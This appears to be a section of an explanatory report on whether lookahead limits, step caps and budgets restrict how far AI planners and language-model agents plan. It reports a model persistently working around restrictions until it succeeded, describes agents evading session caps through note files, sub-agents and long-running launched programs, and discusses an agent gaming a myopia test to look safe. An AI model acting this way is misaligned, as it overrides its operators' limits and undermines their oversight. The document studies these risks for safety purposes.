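Shortening the chain can also discard information. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in some problems, the shortened data are no longer enough to determine which policy is best. The paper leaves open which tasks can be shortened safely.

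### Counting time, capping length and charging for duration

A designer can repair a depth limit by measuring plans in primitive steps or seconds. The planner adds up the durations of the options in a plan and ignores any reward after, say, 60 seconds. In the takeover example, a limit of 50 primitive steps restores the result in the first row of the table, whatever options the planner has.

To enforce a time limit, the planner needs a separate estimate of how long each option takes, because the standard model doesn't contain that. For example, if one option always takes 7 steps and another takes 1 step half the time and 27 steps the other half, the second takes 14 steps on average. But with γ = 0.9, the discounted transition probabilities in each option's model sum to about 0.48 over all possible end states.

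A model that jumps predicts the end of an option and nothing in between, so the planner can't cut off an option at the time limit and count only the part before it. It has to accept or reject the whole option. HWM's macro-actions can also vary in length, which makes a plan's total length harder to calculate. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) trains its model so that longer subgoals correspond to larger jumps in the network's internal space. This gives the planner a rough signal of duration, which is a weak basis for a hard limit. The choice between steps and seconds matters too, since a controller that acts 50 times a second takes 18,000 steps in six minutes. A later section discusses how an outsider could check which unit a system uses.

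Capping each option's length is simpler. Sutton and colleagues allow an option to time out if it can keep track of how long it has been running, and Harutyunyan and colleagues note that the theory still holds if every option stops after some maximum number of steps. Five options of at most 60 seconds cover at most five minutes. In the takeover example, five options of at most 10 steps again cover at most 50 steps, so the planner never takes over.

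A cap on an option's length has to count primitive steps. Suppose an option makes ten decisions, each of which starts an option that makes ten decisions of its own, and each of those lasts ten steps. The whole option then lasts 1,000 steps, even though no part of it breaks a rule of "ten at most". A time-out can also stop an option at a bad moment, such as halfway through a lane change, so designers have to give each option a safe way to end early.

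Replacing the cap with a penalty on duration, such as 0.1 points per primitive step, does little to prevent the takeover. Working for 100 steps takes as long as taking over for 50 steps and then working for 50, so the planner loses 10 points either way and the threshold stays at R = 2. The penalty only discourages plans that last longer than their alternatives. Discounting by duration works better here because it reduces the weight of rewards that come late in a plan.

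*When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) adds a "deliberation cost", a penalty for ending an option and choosing a new one, because making decisions takes computing time. The penalty encourages longer options, so a system trained this way tends to cover more time with each decision.

Replanning more often doesn't shorten how far ahead the agent plans either. Sutton and colleagues show that an agent can do better by interrupting an option as soon as another looks more valuable. The agent can then react to surprises within a step, but it still compares options by what they lead to over their whole length. The planner in HWM replanned at every step on the robot arm and could still accept a temporary loss for a later gain.

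### One keystroke, lasting effects

None of these repairs deals fully with a single action that has long-lasting effects. Suppose a planner on a computer has H = 5, no leaf value, and actions that usually take one second. One of its actions starts a program and waits an hour for the result. A limit counted in actions treats this as one step, and a limit in seconds rules it out.

Another action starts a trading program and leaves it running. The action takes only a second, so it passes a limit of either kind. The planner counts only what the program earns in the next few seconds, so next year's profits give it no reason to start the program. But it will start the program for even a small immediate gain, and the program will keep trading long after the planner's window has closed. The program may also plan as far ahead as its own author allowed. If the planner's model predicts the program's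 final profit in one jump, the launch works like a year-long option, and even a planner with H = 1 will take that profit into account.

The factory controller that dumped waste had the same blind spot. A designer can forbid such actions, or require that any program the system launches stop when the planning window ends. These rules work only if the designer can recognise which actions need restricting. Language-model agents raise the problem in a more general form when they hand work to other agents, as a later section explains.

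## Can a trained network look further ahead than its search does?

A depth limit is a number in the program that runs a search. In AlphaZero and the truck controller, a neural network proposes moves or scores positions, and H has no effect on what that network computes from a given input. If the network has learned to work through several future moves internally, the system can look several moves ahead even when its search is one step deep or it doesn't search at all.

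People on AI safety forums have made the same point about language models. Engineers can limit the part of a system that plans explicitly, but the limit doesn't stop other parts from planning. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, learned to predict text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so its horizon seems to be a single token. But the next word depends on where the sentence is heading, so a model that works out the rest of the sentence internally will predict the next word better.

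Researchers have since looked for such planning inside trained networks with two main tools. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict information, such as a future move, from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. In an *intervention*, researchers change the activations and check whether the output changes, which is better evidence that the network uses the information.

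### Future moves inside a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied whether the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine built like AlphaZero, looks ahead or relies on rules of thumb. They removed the engine's search and kept the policy network, which takes a position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass.

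The researchers started with 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation. They kept the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a smaller version could not. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a pawn captures it, and White's rook delivers checkmate. They count each player's turn as a move, so the checkmate is the third move.

Leela's network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers ran it on a slightly altered board and copied the activations of one square into its run on the original board. When they did this for the square where the third move would land, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, the log odds of the correct first move fell by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential of the unrelated squares had an average effect of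 only 0.55.

One component of the network often carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. The network has about 1.5 million numbers similar to those in this component, and setting just one of the component's numbers to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe identified the third move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

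This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead in the hard puzzles it solves. Jenner and colleagues didn't test ordinary positions, and they don't know exactly how the network looks ahead. They also followed a single line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares alternatives.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the same player's third and fourth. The evidence gets weaker with distance. Probes for the seventh move had low accuracy, though better than on a random network, and Cruz suggests that the seventh move is close to the network's limit. In 609 positions with two about equally good first moves, disrupting the later moves of one line often made the network favour the other, which would be expected if it were comparing the two lines. Cruz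 can't rule out that the network uses sophisticated pattern matching instead of planning.

A network may also look further ahead than its moves suggest, which could mislead a tester who sees only the moves. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move each layer of Leela's network would have chosen. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a different move, usually a quieter and safer one. The look-ahead still worked in these puzzles, and a probe could identify the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy. When the researchers shifted the activations away from a preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles.

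### Plans in a box-pushing game

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make a level unsolvable, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025) studies a network that learned Sokoban from rewards alone. Its designers gave it no search algorithm and no explicit model of the game, but it has an internal memory that it updates three times before each move.

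The researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, whether the agent would push a box off it at any later point in the level, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from the boxes to the targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the network replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before acting, the routes became more accurate.

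The researchers then changed the plans directly. In 200 levels with a short route and a long one, they altered the network's memory so that it represented the long route. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent walked the long way in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, compared with 28 to 34 per cent after random changes of similar size. It pushed a box the long way in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 per cent after random changes.

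In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the plan inside their network predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. At the start of a level, the network sometimes walked in circles, which gave it more time to compute before it pushed a box, and its training encouraged this. A cap on computation per step may therefore do little to limit how far ahead a network plans if it can take extra steps.

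Members of the same team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, have since partly worked out how the network plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found parts of its memory that each represent pushing a box in one direction. The connections between them encode how each push changes a box's position, so the network has learned part of a model of the game.

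These results show that a system without any search can plan. They don't show that short-sighted training produces planning, because reinforcement learning gave the network credit for rewards that came later in the level. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in a general environment.

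### Articles and rhymes

Language models are closer to the forum argument, because their basic training scores one token at a time. The best-known result comes from a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes how the model had to continue a poem that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model planned one line of verse, ending in "rabbit", and an internal representation of that word influenced the words leading up to it. When the researchers changed the representation, both the final word and the words before it changed.

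Hanna and Ameisen propose a strict definition based on this finding. A model plans if an internal representation of a later word causes the model both to write that word and to choose earlier words that fit it. A probe that predicts the later word isn't enough to show planning, because it would also succeed on a model that always writes the same word.

Researchers tested whether language models plan words ahead, using five open Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One prompt described someone who handles financial records, and the model had to continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" instead of "a", the model must already represent the noun that comes next. The largest model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features that represented the planned noun made "an" less likely, and amplifying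 them helped models that had chosen wrongly.

This is planning only two words ahead. On rhyming couplets, the larger Qwen-3 models produced a rhyme more than half the time and often represented one internally early on, but they seldom planned far ahead. Hanna and Ameisen found no sign that the models shaped the line to fit the rhyme.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran a similar test on three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. They probed the models at the line break, before the second line starts, for information about the rhyming word, which comes about eight tokens later on average. In the largest models, the probes predicted that word well. In ordinary text, probes looking eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from how common each word is.

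Ma and Rui replaced the activations at the line break with those from a poem with another rhyme. Only Google's Gemma-3-27B then tended to use the other rhyme, in up to 63 per cent of attempts. This estimate is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts. The change had almost no effect on the other models, which had information about the rhyme at the line break but didn't rely on it there. They took the rhyme from the last word of the first line while writing the second.

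The distances found so far are up to about eight tokens in text, seven moves in chess and 50 steps in Sokoban, which are short compared with the schemes that worry safety researchers. These figures depend on what the researchers tested, so they are not upper limits. Both 2026 studies found more signs of planning in larger language models, although size alone didn't make a model rely on that planning. Models that write out their reasoning can also plan in their visible text, which the next section covers.

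### Myopic training and myopic cognition

A developer can try to prevent long-range planning through *myopic training* of the whole system, which scores each action only by what happens immediately or soon after. The goal is *myopic cognition*, meaning that the system's own reasoning gives no weight to later consequences. *Open Problems with Myopia* argues that myopic training may not be enough to produce myopic cognition, and acknowledges that nobody has defined the latter term precisely yet.

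Leela's network shows one way a network can learn to look ahead even when its training scores each position separately. The score measured how well the network matched the moves a search had chosen, and it included no reward from later in the game. But the search had looked far ahead to choose those moves, so the network could do well by looking ahead too. Training on approval, as in MONA, can pass on foresight in the same way.

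In the post's main example, pressing a button gives an agent 1 point in the current episode and takes away 10 points in the next one. An agent that counts only the current episode presses the button, but one that gives the next episode a weight of more than 0.1 does not.

Suppose developers train both kinds of agent in ordinary episodes, without a button, where nothing carries over from one episode to the next. Both agents behave identically, so training can't select between them, and the developers could end up with the far-sighted agent without knowing it. The difference appears only when an action in one episode starts to affect another, which may first happen after release.

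Adding the button to training would help, but it wouldn't settle the matter. Even an agent that counts only its current episode might choose not to press it, because, as in the earlier reasoning about copies, it may take its own choice as a sign of what its predecessors chose.

Uncertainty about time can have the same effect, even on an agent that cares only about its own reward at the present step. Suppose that pressing the button instead takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses the button. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is already past step 1,000 doesn't, because it expects to lose more than the 1 point it would gain.

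Whether an agent presses the button also depends on its goal. A completely short-sighted agent could have the goal of leaving the button alone. The post points out that any sequence of actions fits some myopic goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic never guarantees that it is safe. Its author thinks training is unlikely to produce the worst of these goals, such as doing well in training.

### Incentives that cross episodes

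Training may also reward far-sighted behaviour by accident. The usual reference is *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, by Krueger and colleagues, whose title refers to systems that change the situations they will face later. One of its tests is meant to reveal whether an agent takes account of later episodes. It uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if both cooperate. According to *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, the paper showed that short-term rewards and a discount factor of 0 don't completely remove the incentive to consider later episodes.

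The button example shows how this can happen. If training adjusts each action using only the reward from its own episode, it favours pressing. But suppose the developers also train many agents side by side, compare their total scores over 100 linked episodes, and copy the best ones. An agent that always presses scores 100 − 990 = −890, and an agent that never presses scores 0. Copying therefore favours agents that don't press, even though each agent's own training never adjusted an action using reward from a later episode. The same problem arises with the agents in an earlier section that work for one day and then shut down.

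A comment on *Open Problems with Myopia* uses this distinction to argue that current methods mostly push agents towards pressing, as long as their training includes similar situations. The commenter is less confident about agents that are unsure where they are in time. Another comment argues that developers probably can't produce myopia by rewarding behaviour alone, and that training will have to act on the network's internal workings. The debate continues: a forum post from February 2026 that links back to this one has the title *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*

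### Predicting the future without paying for it

One reply to the forum argument is that looking ahead differs from giving weight to later outcomes. A language model that has planned the word "accountant" chooses "an" because "an" is the most likely next word. Planning the noun makes the model's current prediction more accurate, and the model gives up nothing. An agent that is far-sighted in the sense that matters for safety would accept a worse result now to get a better one later.

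Basic language-model training gives a model little reason to sacrifice accuracy on the next word to make later text easier to predict. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be A or B, and the text after A is much harder to predict. The best prediction is 50 per cent for each. If the model puts only 30 per cent on A, its average error on that word (the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the right word) rises from about 0.69 to 0.78. This doesn't make the later text any easier to predict, because the training text is already written and the model's prediction can't change what comes next.

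Training text can teach far-sighted behaviour, because people plan when they write. A model trained to predict a far-sighted chess player will give up a knight for a later checkmate, as Leela's network does. In such cases it makes little practical difference whether the network gives weight to the checkmate or only predicts a player who does, but the distinction matters most for outcomes that the training examples don't cover.

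Later training may change this. Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's judgements determine the reward for a whole answer. Evan Murphy and a co-author expect this to make models less myopic, because training can then reinforce an early word for what comes after it.

*Steering Behaviour: Testing for Non-Myopia in Language Models* proposes a test for whether a language model gives up accuracy on the next word to make later text easier to predict. The model chooses between words, and the prompt is arranged so that one option, say A, is likely to lead to text that is hard to predict. In a control prompt, A has no such consequence. If the model avoids A in both prompts, the cause may be a bias against the word or a pattern in the prompt. If it avoids A much more often when A is likely to lead to hard-to-predict text,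 it is probably making the trade-off.

Another proposed test inserts long runs of a made-up word at random points in a text. A model that accepts early losses in exchange for easy predictions later might predict the start of a run more often than runs actually start. A model could learn to continue a run just by recognising repetition, so the test has to measure how often the model starts one.

The button could serve as a similar test for agents, especially if researchers also looked inside the network. If they found with a probe that the network represents the 10-point loss in the next episode, but the agent pressed the button anyway, this would suggest that it predicts the loss but doesn't take it into account when choosing. If the agent refrained, but started pressing when researchers removed that representation, then the loss was probably why it refrained. It might still have been reasoning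 about its copies, so the researchers would also need to vary what it believes about them.

An agent that presses the button hasn't necessarily passed the test. If it has long-term goals and recognises the test, it might press the button so that its developers consider it safe. The chess, Sokoban and poetry experiments don't settle this, because they tested for planning within a single game, level or poem, and not whether a network would give up reward in one episode to gain something in another.

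## Do step caps, reasoning budgets and replanning loops limit how far ahead language-model agents plan?

A language model can plan in writing as well as inside its network. If asked for a ten-year plan for a bakery, it can list milestones for all ten years in one reply of about 400 words. That reply takes one turn, a few seconds and very little money. The limits developers usually place on language models wouldn't prevent it, because they restrict how much a system computes or does, and a plan can reach far into the future without needing much of either.

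The limits matter most for language-model agents, which consist of a model and a program that calls it repeatedly. The model outputs an action, such as running code or opening a web page. The program carries out the action and includes the result in the next call.

| Limit | What it bounds | Why it doesn't stop the ten-year plan |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning budget | The tokens a model may spend thinking before it answers or acts | The plan needs only a few hundred words |
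| Context window | The text a model can take in at once | The plan fits on a page |
| Step cap | The actions or turns in one session | Writing the plan takes one turn, and later sessions can carry it out |
| Clock time | How long a session lasts | Programs and orders from the session can keep running after it ends |
| Money or tool calls | What a session may spend | A cheap action can have effects years later |

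The reasoning budget looks most like a depth limit, since it cuts the model's thinking short. Suppose a model has three options at every step of a plan and uses 30 tokens to describe each step. Comparing all five-step plans takes 363 descriptions, or about 10,900 tokens. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, the model can't make that comparison, but it can still describe a single plan of 66 steps. The budget doesn't limit the size of each step either, because "open a second shop" takes about as many tokens as "open the oven door". A tighter budget will therefore probably make a model's long plans worse before it makes them shorter.

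The context window mainly restricts how much of the past a model can use. When a long session fills it, the program has to drop or summarise older text. A step cap and a time limit are fixed deadlines, and they would limit how far ahead an agent planned if it pursued only rewards within its session. But a language model gets its goal from the text it receives, which can specify an outcome years after the session ends.

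Step caps are still useful because an agent that stops after 50 actions has fewer chances to make mistakes, and a person can review its work before restarting it.

### Three kinds of loop

In the simplest loop, the model chooses one action at a time. The program sends it the task, the history so far and a list of tools, then runs the action it returns and adds the result to the history. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches the step cap. The loop nominally has a lookahead depth of 1, but the model receives the whole task before every choice and may write several paragraphs about the rest of the job before naming the next action. Its judgement about the rest of the job then acts as the leaf value in a one-step search.

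The second kind of loop is closer to model predictive control. *Receding Horizon Planning and Plan Commitment in Agent Reasoning Loops*, an online tutorial, describes it with two numbers, the H steps that the agent plans and the K steps that it carries out before it has to plan again. The tutorial's example is a research agent that can search the web, extract facts and write up an answer:

1. The model lists at most three next steps, each with a tool to use and the result it expects.
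2. The program carries out the first step.
3. A further call to the model checks whether the result fits the expectation.
4. If it does, the program goes on to the next step. If it doesn't, or if the list has run out, the model writes a new plan with all the earlier results in view.
5. The loop ends when the model has written its answer, or one action after the fourth revision of the plan.

With these settings the agent can take up to 13 actions, although its horizon is 3. The horizon only limits how much of the model's plan the program keeps, which is the first three steps. The model is given the full question when it writes the plan, so its choice of those three steps may depend on what it would do in the tenth.

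The tutorial also recommends that an agent pause at the edge of its window and ask whether the goal is still achievable from there. The answer is a leaf value in words, covering everything between the edge and the goal. The tutorial suggests keeping a broad plan, such as "retrieve, then synthesize, then verify", across many steps and revising only the details. A three-step limit on the details doesn't limit the broad plan, whose phases work like the long-lasting actions in an earlier section.

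The number of steps an agent carries out before replanning can matter as much as the number it plans. In the cash-in game, for example, the planner that waited forever would collect 3 points if it carried out all three steps of its plan before replanning.

The third kind of loop searches a tree, as a chess program does. The model proposes several actions from the current web page. The program tries them, and a model scores each resulting page by how promising it looks for the task. The program then continues from the most promising page until its budget runs out. Trying actions is easy if the agent can undo them, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. A designer can avoid this problem by running the search in a copy of the environment or by having a language model predict the result of each action, though the predictions may be wrong.

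### What happens when web agents search further

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (2024) tested the third kind of loop with OpenAI's GPT-4o on VisualWebArena, a set of realistic websites for testing agents. The search could look up to five actions ahead, with five options at each point. A separate budget limited how many positions it could expand before the agent had to commit to the best sequence of actions it had found.

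On 200 tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 24.5 per cent without search and 37.0 per cent with a budget of 20 expansions. This 25-task difference is unlikely to be chance. The budget covered less than 3 per cent of the 781 positions in a full tree of this size. When the researchers varied the depth and the number of options separately, success generally rose with each, and the agent needed both to do well.

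When the open model LLaVA scored the leaves instead of GPT-4o, the success rate was 30.0 per cent. The gap is only 14 tasks, so chance could explain it, but it fits the earlier pattern of better leaf values making up for a shallow search.

*WebOperator* (2025) describes a later tree-search agent that takes account of the type of each action and whether it can safely backtrack. With GPT-4o on WebArena, a related set of test websites, it succeeded in 42.7 per cent of tasks with a budget of 10 steps and 54.6 per cent with 20. Two earlier tree-search agents using the same model succeeded in 35.8 and 37.2 per cent with 20 steps. WebOperator therefore did better than either of them with half the budget, so an agent's budget alone isn't enough to infer how well it plans.

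A budget doesn't determine how deep a search goes either. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) studied agents that answer questions by combining several facts, such as the birthplace of a film's director. With OSS-20B, a small open model, the ordinary agent gave exactly the right answer to 26.8 per cent of questions. Arranging its reasoning as an unguided tree reduced this to 21.5 per cent, because the search spread its fixed budget over many dead ends. When scores guided the search but it ignored the remaining budget, it tended to keep going deeper along whatever looked promising. The paper's method corrected this by letting the remaining budget influence which branch the search expanded next.

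These results come from models much weaker than those of late 2026 and may not carry over. A stronger model may gain less from an outside search because it does more of the planning in its own reasoning, or it may gain more because it supplies better leaf values. The tasks also end within a session, so the experiments show how search helps an agent reach a nearby goal, but not whether a shallower search would stop it from pursuing a distant one.

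### Agents that know what they have left

Telling an agent its limit doesn't ensure that the agent stays within it. *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) tested agents on tasks with a fixed budget and a price for each tool. Strong models often overspent, even with a cost update after every call, because they repeated failed attempts and explored without result. To guarantee the limit, the program running the agent has to refuse calls that would exceed it.

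Developers nevertheless have good reason to tell the agent its budget. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) introduced Budget Tracker, a small add-on that shows the agent how much of its allowance for each tool it has used and how much remains. At the start, it also advises the agent on how to use tools when the budget is large or small. The add-on is meant to let the agent adapt its strategy without further training.

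Telling an agent how much of its budget remains can lead it to plan further ahead. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gives a model $10,000 to spend on web searches while it answers 500 questions, and varies the price of a search. In one version, the prompt states how many searches the model can still afford. In another, the model gets the running totals and has to work this out. At $100 a search, it can afford 100 searches, or one for every five questions. A model that considers only the current question will search whenever that might help and may run out of money early. To use the money well, it has to save some for later questions, so the budget gives it a reason to think about all 500.

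Like the simulated one-legged robot, an agent that can see its deadline can plan around it. It might end by writing a summary that helps the next session, or submit a rushed answer just before the cap.

Current agents are unreliable at judging how much of their budget they will still need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict, at every step, a lower and an upper bound on the resources they would need to finish, and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. These resources could be the agent's own computation or the resources its actions used. Across five leading agents and four environments, stronger agents weren't necessarily better at this. The correlation between strength and budget awareness was about 0.35, though this figure is rough because there were so few agents. The study also found that training can improve the skill.

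### One goal, many sessions

A cap on a session limits a project only if the project ends with the session. The usual way round it is an outer loop, a short program that starts one session after another:

1. The program starts a fresh session with the goal and a file of notes.
2. The model reads the notes, works until it nears its cap, and adds what it has done and what should come next.
3. The session ends, and the program starts another with an empty context window and the same goal.

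Each session can stay within its limits on tokens, turns and time while the project runs for months. Suppose an agent can take 10 actions per session and uses one to read its notes and one to write them. The 50-step takeover from earlier sections then needs seven sessions. The cap adds a few actions of overhead, but the takeover is still worthwhile if the goal covers a long enough period.

The daily bank-account agent from an earlier section avoided this because each copy counted only its own day's money. A language model in an outer loop may not be limited in this way. If it is instructed to make the account grow over the year, preparing tomorrow's trade is part of its job, and its notes carry that preparation forward. The long horizon then comes from a text file, outside both the model and its search.

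Notes also fix one fault of a receding horizon, the endless postponement in the cash-in game. An agent that reads "collect the prize in two steps" in its own notes can stick to that plan, which makes it better at its job but also more capable of following a long scheme.

Deleting the notes is only a partial safeguard, because a fresh session may still be able to work out what the last one was doing from a half-written program, a calendar entry or a message waiting for a reply. It is safer to have a person read the notes and check the work before each restart, but many people use such loops to avoid being involved at every restart.

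An agent can also get past a cap by handing work to *sub-agents*, which are further sessions that it starts. If a session is capped at 20 actions and each action starts a sub-agent with the same cap, the total is 420 actions, or 8,420 if the sub-agents do the same. Sub-agents also let an agent use information from more text than its context window can hold. If the first 20 sub-agents each read 100,000 tokens of documents and return a 500-token summary, they read 2 million tokens in total but add only 10,000 to the parent's window.

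A designer can partly close this gap by giving an agent and all its sub-agents one shared budget and limiting the levels of delegation. The program that makes the model calls can count them all. This restores the limit on activity, but the agents may still use the budget to pursue a distant goal. The designer also has to prevent agents from starting anything that runs outside the counting program, as the planner did when it left a trading program running.

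### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model built to work unaided for very long periods. When OpenAI gave employees limited access to it, the model took unwanted actions that the company's tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it, in one case for about an hour until it succeeded.

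A shorter time limit might have ended that attempt. But persistence also made the model useful, since OpenAI credits the model with disproving a long-standing conjecture in geometry. Even with a shorter limit, an outer loop that kept notes could have let the next session resume the attempt.

The case also showed a weakness in checking one action at a time, because each step could look acceptable even though the sequence led to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI therefore added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can pause it and alert the user. It also built new tests from the failures, gave users a better view of long sessions, and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, because its models had become worse at remembering them as sessions went on. None of these changes reduces how far ahead the model may plan.

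OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The evidence is limited, since the company assessed its own system and the model doesn't always attempt the same thing again in a replay.

Because agents have trouble remembering instructions, late in a long session they may stop following a limit stated only in the prompt, such as "stop when the report is finished" or "don't plan beyond this week." In an outer loop, the notes might also keep the goal but omit the limit.

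### What METR's time horizon measures

A ten-year plan has little effect unless something can carry it out. The best-known measure of how much work agents can carry out is the *time horizon* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability. It has little to do with how far ahead the agent plans. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

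METR first estimates how long each task takes people. It then runs the agent on every task several times and fits a curve for the probability of success on a task that takes a person t hours:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here h is the 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80 per cent horizon, the length at which P is 0.8, is h × (1/4)^(1/β) (METR, 2026). An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours has an 80 per cent horizon of 4 hours if β is 1, but 1 hour if β is 0.5.

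METR's time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so repeating short jobs doesn't lengthen the horizon.

A long time horizon doesn't require looking far ahead. METR's typical example of a task that takes several hours is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only given what the agent has already tried. An agent with a good memory could do this one step at a time, with almost no lookahead. Conversely, writing a ten-year plan for a bakery is a short task, so an agent with a one-hour time horizon could do it.

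The measure still bears on safety, because an agent that can complete longer tasks is better able to carry out the long plans it writes. In a January 2026 post for METR (2026), one of the main researchers behind the measure estimated that horizons double every six to seven months over the long run, and said they had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the original paper. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from under 2 hours to over 20.

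Newer models then became too capable for the tasks to measure well. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The lengths of the longest tasks were also partly guesswork, because METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more. For METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes added tasks that take people far longer than the old ones. Progress was still exponential on some abilities.

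The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

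Equal proportional increases in the time horizon may not be equally hard either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes a person. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

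Models handle much shorter tasks in everyday work than on the benchmark. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with figures that Google and OpenAI released about their staff's use of AI. At 80 per cent success, the models managed tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations from the benchmark gave task lengths 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

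Part of the gap comes from how the two sides measure time. METR's human testers start each task without background knowledge, and an expert who knows the project might finish up to ten times faster. Much of the rest may come from the kind of work. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have results a program can check, whereas requests inside a company are often vague and depend on earlier decisions. Naam's comparison mixes different sets of tasks, so the multiples are approximate, but a gap this large is hard to explain by measurement alone.

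METR's November update points to a similar weakness. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has brought the largest gains where a program can check the answer, and it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Success is especially slow to confirm when a plan's results take ten years to appear, so an agent's time horizon on software tasks is probably a poor guide to the quality of such a plan.

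## Is a depth limit easier to enforce and verify than a discount factor?

A developer who claims that a system plans only a few steps ahead may have to convince others, such as customers, auditors or regulators. Five tests cover most of what an outsider would want to know. The table has two columns for the discount factor because a planner may use γ in every decision, or γ may have been used only to train a network.

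| Test | Lookahead depth H | γ in a planner's formula | γ used only in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the designer state it exactly? | Yes, given a unit of time and a leaf value | Yes, given a unit of time | Yes, but only as a fact about the training |
| Can a program enforce it while the system runs? | Yes, by counting steps | Yes, by weighting rewards | No |
| Can an inspector read it from code or logs? | Yes | Yes | Only from training records |
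| Can a tester infer it from behaviour? | Seldom | Seldom | Seldom |
| Can an engineer turn it into a guarantee? | Yes, if the leaf value is zero or known | Only if rewards have an upper limit | Not for the finished network |

### A loop bound and a training setting

In a planner, the depth limit is usually the bound of a loop. The program simulates a step, adds its reward, and repeats this H times. An inspector can find the bound in the code and check it against a log of the longest sequence the planner simulated for each decision. The log is needed because the loop bound isn't always the true depth. A chess program that keeps searching while captures are pending might have a nominal depth of 4 and follow some lines for 12 half-moves.

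The counting can also happen outside the planner. If the planner can look ahead only by calling a separate simulator for the next state, the simulator can be built to return nothing past step H. A timer is a cruder backup. If each simulated step takes at least a millisecond, a planner that has to return a plan within 20 milliseconds can't look more than 20 steps ahead, but the same timer would allow 200 steps on a computer ten times as fast.

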